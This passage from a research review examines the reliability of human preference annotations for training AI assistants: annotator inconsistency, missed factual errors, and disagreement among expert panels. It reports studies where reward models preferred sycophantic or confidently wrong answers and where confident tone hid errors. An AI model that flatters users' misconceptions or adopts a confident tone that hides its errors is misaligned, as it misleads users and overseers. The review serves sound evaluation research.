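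The format may still change what annotators pay attention to. In one case, Bansal and colleagues found that annotators rated the denser response higher but favoured accuracy when they compared the two directly. In another, annotators who compared the responses liked the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down heavily. These examples show that annotators can disagree about density or about accuracy on the same pair, depending on whether researchers ask for ratings or a comparison. Because the effects were opposite, they don't establish that either format generally favours style over accuracy.

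The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on ratings and one on comparisons, to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over the original assistant by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.

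### Similar prompts in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in an existing dataset, PRISM. They found cases in which one annotator had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They counted a case as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 or more points out of 100. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of such cases.

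The 56.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Its main table lists 683 cases, of which 136 (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 cases, of which 55% were inconsistent. The 56.4% seems to belong with the larger set, but the paper does not explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that two responses to the same prompt can deserve different scores, such as 85 for a good answer and 40 for a bad one. Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half the cases the scores were for different responses.

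The appendix gives another reason to doubt the 56.4%. If large gaps came mainly from people judging the same thing differently, they should become less common as the prompts become more alike. Instead, they occurred in 55% of cases with identical prompts and about 52% of cases with prompt similarity between 0.6 and 0.9. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the stable rate as a sign that their result is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores mostly reflect differences between responses, which prompt similarity doesn't measure.

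Of the 136 cases, 44 are true repeats, with the same prompt, response and model. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 once and 15 another time. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their large gaps between scores, which average 35 points, so they don't measure how often people change their scores on a repeat.

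Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator probably had no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple factual question. They thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot in another 14, for instance when scoring the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on the type of content.

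Even a real change in scores may not change which response an annotator prefers. An annotator who scores two responses 60 and 40 one day and 80 and 60 the next still prefers the first. For preference data, the important measure is how often the choice changes.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases. In 240 of those cases (36%), the ratings differed by 15 points or more.

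Many of those gaps matched what the researchers expected. They considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent and expected one prompt in each of the other four to be rated more harmful. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second prompt 23 points more harmful on average. By the appendix's definitions, 106 of the 240 gaps were differences of more than 15 points in the expected direction.

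The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In those pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor. Inconsistency, like disagreement, varied with the subject. The rate was 24% for the reactor prompts but 5% for two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, which nearly everyone rated harmless both times.

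### A repeat after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test-retest study of preference pairs. Participants compared two answers to each question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
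|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The plausible range is even wider because the comparisons come from ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

Participants failed to repeat their choice about a third of the time, although some may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response. Two common explanations for disagreement don't apply here. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted. The researchers had also used a language model to choose pairs with substantial differences, so it is unlikely that most of the responses were nearly interchangeable.

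Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged the same responses in two formats, by rating them and by comparing them directly. When they preferred a response in the direct comparison, their ratings favoured it in roughly 62–68% of cases, depending on how often their ratings tied. That is close to the 68% for people who repeated the same task. The two groups judged very different material, but the similarity suggests that much of the inconsistency between formats would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same.

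The 68% rate at which annotators agreed with themselves is lower than the 73% agreement between annotators in earlier datasets, probably because the comparisons about personal memories were harder or because the small sample is misleading. It isn't evidence that people agree with others more than with themselves. If each judgement is independent, annotators labelling the same pairs will, on average, agree with themselves at least as often as with each other.

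### Swapped choices and judgements of similarity

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choice was switched. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked, and they did not report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus but, after the swap, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

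The experiment is mainly evidence against relying on annotators' stated reasons, since people readily gave reasons for choices they had not made. It doesn't show that 91% of choices are arbitrary, because the page showed only one response and people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had selected. They might have made the same choice again if they had seen both, and some explanations matched the original choice.

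Wu's participants also agreed with Anthropic's original labels 56.1% of the time, less often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators (63%). If both options are chosen equally often, 56.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.12.

People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the same pairs after a delay with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity). Agreement was higher for similarity of form (0.606) than of meaning (0.329). The annotators seem to have had lasting differences in how they judged similarity, especially of meaning. Preferences may be less stable than these ratings, because an annotator can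 see clearly how two responses differ without knowing which is better.

### How much disagreement can be stable taste

Disagreement between people can reflect stable taste only to the extent that it exceeds how much each person disagrees with their own earlier labels, as in the formula from Saravanan and colleagues.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's results allow a rough estimate of how much more students disagree with each other than with themselves. If opposite choices count as 4 and a tie against a choice counts as 1, as in a quadratic-weighted kappa, disagreement between two students averages 0.98 per pair for direct comparisons and 0.88 for ratings. Disagreement between one student's ratings and comparisons averages 0.76, which is 22% lower than the figure for comparisons and 14% lower than the figure for ratings.

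These percentages probably understate the lasting differences, because the change of format makes each student disagree with themselves more. Students' memory of their earlier answers would have the opposite effect. Repeating the task in the same format, after a gap long enough for students to forget their answers, would give a better estimate.

The excess disagreement may also come from annotators interpreting the criterion differently, rather than from taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent while judging different things. This is a particular concern for Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, which left the students to define "quality".

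Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement reflects individual taste therefore needs evidence that annotators would make the same choices again. The estimate from the students suggests that much of the disagreement might disappear if annotators repeated the task, but it comes from different annotators and is based on a change of format rather than a true repeat.

Removing inconsistent annotators may not solve the problem. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and that keeping only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among different prompts on the same theme. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones could look inconsistent by that measure, and removing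 such people would raise the harm ratings without making them more reliable.

Having annotators judge some pairs twice would directly measure how consistent they are. Asking each of MultiPref's 189 annotators to judge 20 of their pairs again would have produced nearly 3,800 repeat judgments and added only about 9% to the work.

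## Experiments on whether annotators notice factual errors

Repeat judgements and agreement rates cannot show how often annotators notice factual errors, because an annotator who misses a false claim today will probably miss it again next week, and two annotators who both miss it will agree about the response. Researchers can measure this only if they know where the errors are, either because they planted them or because they checked the facts themselves.

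In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators checked an AI judge's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses. Two endorsed nearly every verdict and agreed with each other on 99.8% of the claims. The third rejected 7.9% of the verdicts, and may have made mistakes or may have been the only one checking carefully. The other two annotators' agreement is consistent with both explanations, and a majority vote would side with them in either case.

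### Errors that everyone, some people or nobody notices

Suppose one of two responses is better written but contains a factual error. Suppose also that all annotators who notice the error choose the accurate response, while 80% of those who miss it choose the one with the error.

| Annotators who notice the error | Annotators who choose the accurate response | Two annotators agree | Majority of five chooses the accurate response |
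|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| 20% | 36% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 80% | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A factual error causes annotators to disagree only when some notice it and others don't, or when they all notice it but disagree about how much it matters. If nobody notices the error, annotators may still disagree, but only about the writing, and most of them choose the false response.

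Annotators agree less when half of them notice a factual error than when none do. A developer who teaches annotators to check facts could therefore see agreement fall as the data improve.

### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how much errors affect the overall scores people give. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models and people. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, refusing a reasonable request and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting information in the prompt). A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

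The researchers then ran a lasso regression, which estimates how many points each kind of error takes off the score and drops the kinds with little measurable effect. Six kinds lowered the scores. Refusals lowered them the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less.

The regression dropped four kinds of error that each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so it doesn't show that people ignore them. In the usual form of lasso, with the penalty that Hosking and colleagues chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by about a full point for the regression to keep it. But the penalty can't explain why refusals weigh more than factual errors, because it shrinks the weights of rarer errors more, and crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2% of texts and factual errors in about 6%.

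Factual errors could have a small effect on scores either because raters missed them or because raters noticed them and didn't mind much. The regression can't separate these explanations. It also covers only errors that other crowdworkers had marked, which were probably the easiest to see.

Of the error types, annotators agreed least on whether a text contained factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64) and most on whether it contained a refusal (0.94). An AC1 of 0.64 implies that individual annotators marked factual errors in at least about 16% of the texts, unless they agreed less often than chance. Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of four annotators, which gave final rates of only 4–8% for the four models and the human writers. The majority vote must therefore have removed most marks for factual errors, because only a minority of a text's annotators had made them.

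Some of those marks were probably wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 error marks that crowdworkers had made in generated text and judged only 45.3% correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test.

Hosking and colleagues also found signs that annotators' overall impression of a response affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, they sometimes showed annotators a response to a different prompt. Annotators marked these responses as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the prompt asked. This supports the idea that correctness and helpfulness have nearly equal kappas in HelpSteer2 partly because annotators mark down the correctness of responses they dislike.

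### Confident and uncertain responses

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Five models wrote 1,500 responses, some of them under a hidden instruction about style. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These results exclude responses that refused the request:

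| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

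The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in confident responses as in uncertain ones, but crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often in the confident responses. For every 11 factual errors the researchers found in confident responses, crowdworkers marked one. They marked about one for every five in responses written without instructions about style, and more than one for every two in uncertain responses.

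The error rates are imprecise estimates. The researchers' percentages match counts of 14 errors in 57 confident responses and 6 in 48 uncertain ones, which give 95% confidence intervals of 15–37% and 6–25%. These intervals overlap, so the true error rate may not be higher for confident responses. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

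The crowdworkers' rates also understate what individuals noticed, because they again come from the majority of four people, with ties counting as half. If each person had the same chance of noticing every error and never raised a false alarm, one person would have noticed about 18% of factual errors in confident responses, 30% in responses with no style instruction and 55% in uncertain ones.

These annotators had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have had little time to do so. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence per pair of responses, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking both responses for seven kinds of error.

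Confidence also correlated strongly with overall scores (0.68). This suggests that training on people's preferences could reward a tone that makes errors harder to notice, although better responses may simply sound more confident.

### Misconceptions without fact-checking

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer a truthful response to a persuasive false one. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One response was sycophantic, agreeing with the misconception, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. The researchers asked them only which response was better and told them not to check outside sources.

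The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each claim was to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The paper's two prominent figures, 95% and 45%, come from Claude 2's reward model, not the crowdworkers. The reward model preferred the sycophantic response to a bare denial 95% of the time across all the misconceptions, and to a full correction 45% of the time on the hardest ones.

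The crowdworkers had no personal reason to favour the sycophantic response, because they were judging somebody else's mistaken belief. Those who chose it may not have known the facts, or may have found it better written. The false responses were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 drafts for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Ordinary errors in an assistant's answers aren't produced this way, so the results can't show how often people miss them.

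The difficulty scale has problems too. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so several levels separate claims it rated almost equally unlikely. Some of the hardest claims are debatable, such as that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking, so someone who prefers a response supporting that claim hasn't necessarily missed a mistake. Sharma and colleagues recommend a larger dataset with more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test.

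They also suggest that combining more people's choices could make a reward model less sycophantic. This would help when most people know the truth, but when most share the misconception, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judgement. In the second row of the earlier table, 36% of individuals choose the accurate response, but only 25% of majorities do.

### Broken web links

Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, although opening a link is much easier than researching a claim. Bai and colleagues call such addresses "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk". They give no rate, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

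If both annotators judging a pair took the invented links as a sign of good research, they would agree in preferring the response that contained them. An annotator who opened the links might disagree, and would then look unreliable in a check based on agreement.

The same paper also tests reward models, rather than annotators, on a more elaborate example about US presidential elections. Anthropic researchers wrote one response that admits ignorance and another that gives a detailed but inaccurate explanation, including a claim that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models scored the second response much higher. They were trained on annotators' choices, so the result may reflect a preference for answers that sound informed, but it doesn't measure how many people would have noticed the error.

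### Newer models, search tools and more time

More recent experiments have given people better tools and had them check responses from newer models. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, come closest to ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual responses to each prompt, then inserted factual errors into one of them. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. The annotators called a tie 18% of the time. When they picked a response, they chose the one without inserted errors 76.8% of the time.

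If annotators who missed the errors chose correctly half the time by luck, the 76.8% accuracy implies that annotators noticed the errors in about 54% of the pairs where they chose a winner. If they missed the errors in every pair they called a tie, they noticed them in about 44% of all pairs. These estimates are rough because the other response could contain GPT-4o mini's own errors, and some annotators may have noticed the inserted errors but still preferred the writing in the response that contained them.

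AI judges with web search scored about 80–81%, slightly better than the annotators. Without a search tool, GPT-4o scored 63% with a minimal prompt and 78% with a more detailed one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue affect people but not the AI judges.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on shared mistakes. In this Google DeepMind study, 475 people used online research to check individual sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's assistant. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right on 80.6% of the 1,918 sentences.

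If each person independently had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, the majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The real majority was wrong almost twice as often as this predicts, so people tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Some of these mistakes may come from confusion about the categories rather than the facts, because the researchers counted "unsupported", "disputed" and even "doesn't require attribution" as "inaccurate". The correct labels also came from human raters, though more reliable ones.

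Accuracy later rose to 82.7% for individual annotators from the same pool. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the annotators also slowed down, from 25 sentences an hour in the first experiment to about 13 across the later ones. The extra time may have helped as much as the practice.

Help from an AI fact-checker had mixed effects. On 280 sentences that were difficult for the fact-checker, showing people its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better on sentences where the verdict was right but worse where it was wrong. Once people had experience, the evidence no longer helped, and the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

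Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar problem when 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third saw only an AI explanation written to justify the answer. The last column follows from the first two and the 30% error rate:

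| What people could consult | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people given AI explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as people given passages. They still got most judgements right because they accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were right.

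People therefore still miss many factual errors, even with newer models and search tools. They caught a larger share of errors in these experiments than in Hosking and colleagues' study, but their tasks were easier. Jain and colleagues' participants checked one sentence at a time, and Irons and colleagues gave people short answers and something to check them against. An annotator comparing two long responses has many more claims to check and usually has to find the sources.

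These newer studies did not vary how confident the responses sounded, so they don't directly test whether a confident tone still makes errors harder to notice. But the AI explanations had a similar effect. People who read a persuasive case for a wrong answer were much less likely to notice the error.

### How many errors disagreement would reveal

The noticing rates from Hosking and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how many factual errors could cause disagreement in a dataset with four annotators per pair, such as MultiPref:

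| Type of response | One annotator notices an error | All four miss it | Some of the four notice it | All four notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 18% | 44% | 55% | 0.1% |
| No style instruction | 30% | 24% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Uncertain | 55% | 4% | 87% | 9% |

On these assumptions, between a quarter and nearly half of the errors in confident or ordinary responses would cause no disagreement because nobody noticed them. The real share is probably higher. The calculation treats all errors as equally easy to notice, but Jain and colleagues' results show that people tend to misjudge the same sentences. Hosking and colleagues also asked people to look for errors, while preference annotators may only be choosing the response they like better. Errors affected overall scores more when the people giving the scores had just checked for errors.

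Annotators may vote the same way even when only some of them notice an error, because those who miss it may choose the accurate response for its style. When each pair has only one judgement, as in most of InstructGPT's training data, an error can't show up as disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues found errors in only 14% of the MultiPref disputes they coded and 24% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. But if annotators rarely noticed factual errors, most disputes could be about style even in a dataset full of such errors.

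Checking the facts in a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed would show how many errors they all miss, although the checkers would need better methods than the annotators had. In Jain and colleagues' most accurate procedure, an AI fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of people with access to its evidence decided the rest. This procedure was still wrong on almost 9% of sentences.

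## Expert panels on the quality of advice

A factually correct response can still give bad advice. An annotator could check every claim in an answer to the 20-year-old who hates university and not know whether the student should leave. Several research groups have therefore asked psychiatrists, counsellors, physicians and other professionals to judge assistants' responses. If professionals agreed closely about advice, a lack of training could explain much of the disagreement among ordinary annotators.

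Two professionals might disagree about the student for three reasons. They might believe different facts, such as how people who drop out usually fare. They might accept the same facts but weigh the risks differently, with one more worried about a break with the father and the other about another year of misery. Or they might recommend the same step but disagree about how to present it, such as how direct to be. We can't tell from a low agreement coefficient which of these happened. Agreement in the published panels ranges from almost none to a great deal.

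### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. The researchers wrote 90 prompts in the voice of people with mental health problems, covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. In one vague prompt, the user describes an after-work routine that has become "more... elaborate", while in the direct version they say they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered the 90 prompts, giving 360 responses.

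Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The rubric described each point on each scale, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A, average | Rater B, average | Rater C, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
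| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
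| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

The intraclass correlations are for a single psychiatrist's ratings, and all fall below 0.40, the usual cutoff for poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the correlations only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because each applied a coherent clinical philosophy, so more calibration or a larger panel would not remove the disagreement.

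### Strictness and the choice between responses

The largest gap is on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a response explains the assistant's limits and advises professional help. Rater A's average was 1.69 points above Rater C's, and Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Across all factors, Rater A gave the higher rating in 52% of comparisons with Rater C and the lower in 15%. Fatigue and misplaced clicks can't produce such consistent gaps over hundreds of responses, so the disagreement is systematic, as Jafari and colleagues say.

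Raters can differ in strictness and still agree about which response is better. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high on boundaries, the others scored it low. But the intraclass correlation for the same factor is slightly positive, which means the ratings weakly tended to rise and fall together. Alpha can be negative purely because some raters are stricter than others. Suppose Rater A gives weak responses a 4 and good ones a 5, Rater B gives them 3 and 4, and Rater C gives them 1 and 2. The three agree perfectly about which responses are better, yet with equal numbers of weak and good responses, their alpha is about −0.3.

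If the same ratings were converted to preference pairs, they would produce few opposite choices on boundaries, even though that factor has the worst coefficient. Four responses to each of 90 prompts make 540 possible pairs. Rater C gave only 28 responses a boundaries score other than 2, and each response appears in three pairs, so Rater C would call at least 84% of the pairs a tie.

Strictness matters much more when a developer uses ratings to decide whether a response is safe enough to release. With a pass mark of 3 on boundaries, Rater A would pass essentially every response and Rater C would fail at least 92% of them. Jafari and colleagues were studying safety testing, where such decisions are common, so their warning about averaging experts' ratings is reasonable there, but it doesn't carry over directly to preference data.

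A narrow range of scores also lowers the coefficients, as it did for coherence in HelpSteer2. Rater C averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm factors, so C's scores had few differences for the other raters to agree with.

Rater C's harm scores also don't support the account of a single coherent outlook behind that psychiatrist's ratings. Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores on the harm factors mean more harm, and they take Rater C's high scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the responses as both more dangerous and less therapeutic. In their rubric, however, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm". If Rater C followed the rubric, Rater C thought the responses were safer than the other two psychiatrists did. If Rater C reversed the scale, some of the disagreement was a mistake.

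### Suicide, self-harm and ADHD

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm and least about those on ADHD. They measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean, which was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. However, the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

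When two psychiatrists give the same rating and the third differs by one point, the measure is 0.44, so even on ADHD the typical disagreement was about that large. If the third differs by two points, the measure doubles. The gap between suicide and ADHD is therefore equivalent to the third psychiatrist differing by two points instead of one on about 30% of ratings. This gap is modest, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256. Each category contains only 36 responses to nine prompts, and a chance difference is more likely to appear when comparing categories from near the two ends of a list of ten.

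The psychiatrists may have weighed the risks of suicide differently, as Jafari and colleagues suggest, or disagreed about how directive an assistant should be. They may also have made different predictions about what a person would do, which can lead experts with the same values to recommend different responses. Suicide is hard to predict. Rater A remarked that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement did only slightly better than chance.

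The ratings don't separate predictions from values. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished how bad an outcome would be from how probable it was. Neither score measured how much risk they thought was worth taking to keep a person talking.

### The psychiatrists' own explanations

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three approaches to judging responses. Rater A put safety first and asked of every response, "could this hurt someone?" Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

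Only one rater held each orientation. Rater A was a child psychiatrist with four years of experience, Rater B was an adult psychiatrist with 13, and Rater C worked with both groups and had eight. With three raters, nobody can tell whether philosophy, specialty, experience or a habit of scoring strictly caused the gaps. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent the profession, and describe their result as an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

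The interviews are also weak evidence of the psychiatrists' reasons at the time of rating. The interviewers asked why ratings had differed, which could prompt psychiatrists to give reasons they hadn't had when rating. Wu's participants did something similar when they readily justified choices they had never made. Because no psychiatrist rated a response twice, the study also can't show which disagreements about individual responses would remain if the psychiatrists rated the same responses again.

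Rater C said they gave high boundaries scores only when a response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Rater C's account is more convincing than most because anyone could check it by looking for the reminder to users in the 28 responses that Rater C did not score a 2.

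The rubric contributed to this dispute. On its scale for boundaries, a response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the referral.

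If the psychiatrists answered two yes-or-no questions about each response, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral, they might agree almost fully on what it contains. They would still disagree about whether an assistant must always say that it is an AI. That may well be a disagreement of principle, but it is one disagreement about policy rather than hundreds about the quality of advice.

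Some of the other disagreement could come from missing information. Rater B explained that a psychiatrist has to imagine who is receiving a response, and that two psychiatrists may imagine different people. The vague prompts leave much to imagine. If raters disagreed more on them than on the direct ones, missing information would be a better explanation than differences in philosophy, but Jafari and colleagues report disagreement by severity, not by directness. They recommend that experts declare their clinical framework before they start rating. Someone could then properly test their claim by trying to predict the ratings from the declared framework alone.

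### A counselling panel with high agreement

Another mental health panel agreed much more than the three psychiatrists, whose highest alpha was 0.209. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 100 real questions from a public counselling forum and collected four answers to each, one from an online therapist and three from AI models. They recruited 100 counsellors and other mental health professionals, and five of them rated each answer. Average alphas were 0.82 for overall quality, 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for how specific the answer was to the person, 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.72 for toxicity.

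Differences in strictness lower alpha, so the professionals must have been similarly strict and ranked the answers similarly. They held 32 kinds of licence or degree and reported 43 areas of expertise. Professionals with varied outlooks can therefore agree about mental health advice.

Part of the contrast comes from the answers, which differed enough in quality to make agreement easier. The average overall score was 4.29 out of 5 for Llama 3.3 and 2.60 for the therapists. The same five people also rated all four answers to a question, which may have encouraged them to compare the answers. They also marked whether each answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give. This yes-or-no judgement was the study's closest measure of boundaries, but Li and colleagues did not calculate alpha for it.

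Li and colleagues also used an unusual statistic, an average of alpha over questions that each had only 20 ratings on each scale. Coefficients from so few ratings are unstable, so a single alpha for the whole dataset would make a fairer comparison with the psychiatrists. The size of the contrast is uncertain until somebody calculates it.

### Physicians and yes-or-no criteria

HealthBench, a 2025 test of how assistants handle medical conversations, has a much larger panel. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its marking criteria, and most of the conversations are synthetic. Physicians also judged whether individual responses met criteria from a set of 34 that several physicians had agreed on. These criteria cover behaviour such as referring emergencies.

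*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one response with one criterion, and two physicians judged nearly every case. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians therefore agreed about 78% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.38 because physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time. This is moderate agreement at best, even though the physicians only had to answer yes or no to a question that other physicians had approved.

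According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's own report puts agreement between physicians at 55–75%. This range and the higher figure probably measure different things. The range is close to the physicians' macro F1 scores (0.57–0.73), which give "met" and "not met" equal weight although "met" is far more common.

Unlike the three psychiatrists, the physicians were about equally strict. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% includes real differences between responses on which both physicians agreed, as well as noise in physicians' judgements of particular cases, but Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as noise. Judging by how often two physicians disagreed, disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation.

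The physicians may have had lasting differences even though identity had a small effect. If one referred every headache to a hospital but was relaxed about rashes, and another had the opposite habits, they could be equally strict on average and still disagree case after case. Mistakes would produce the same kind of disagreement, and the data can't separate the two because no physician judged a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. Experts may be no more consistent than other annotators when a case is close.

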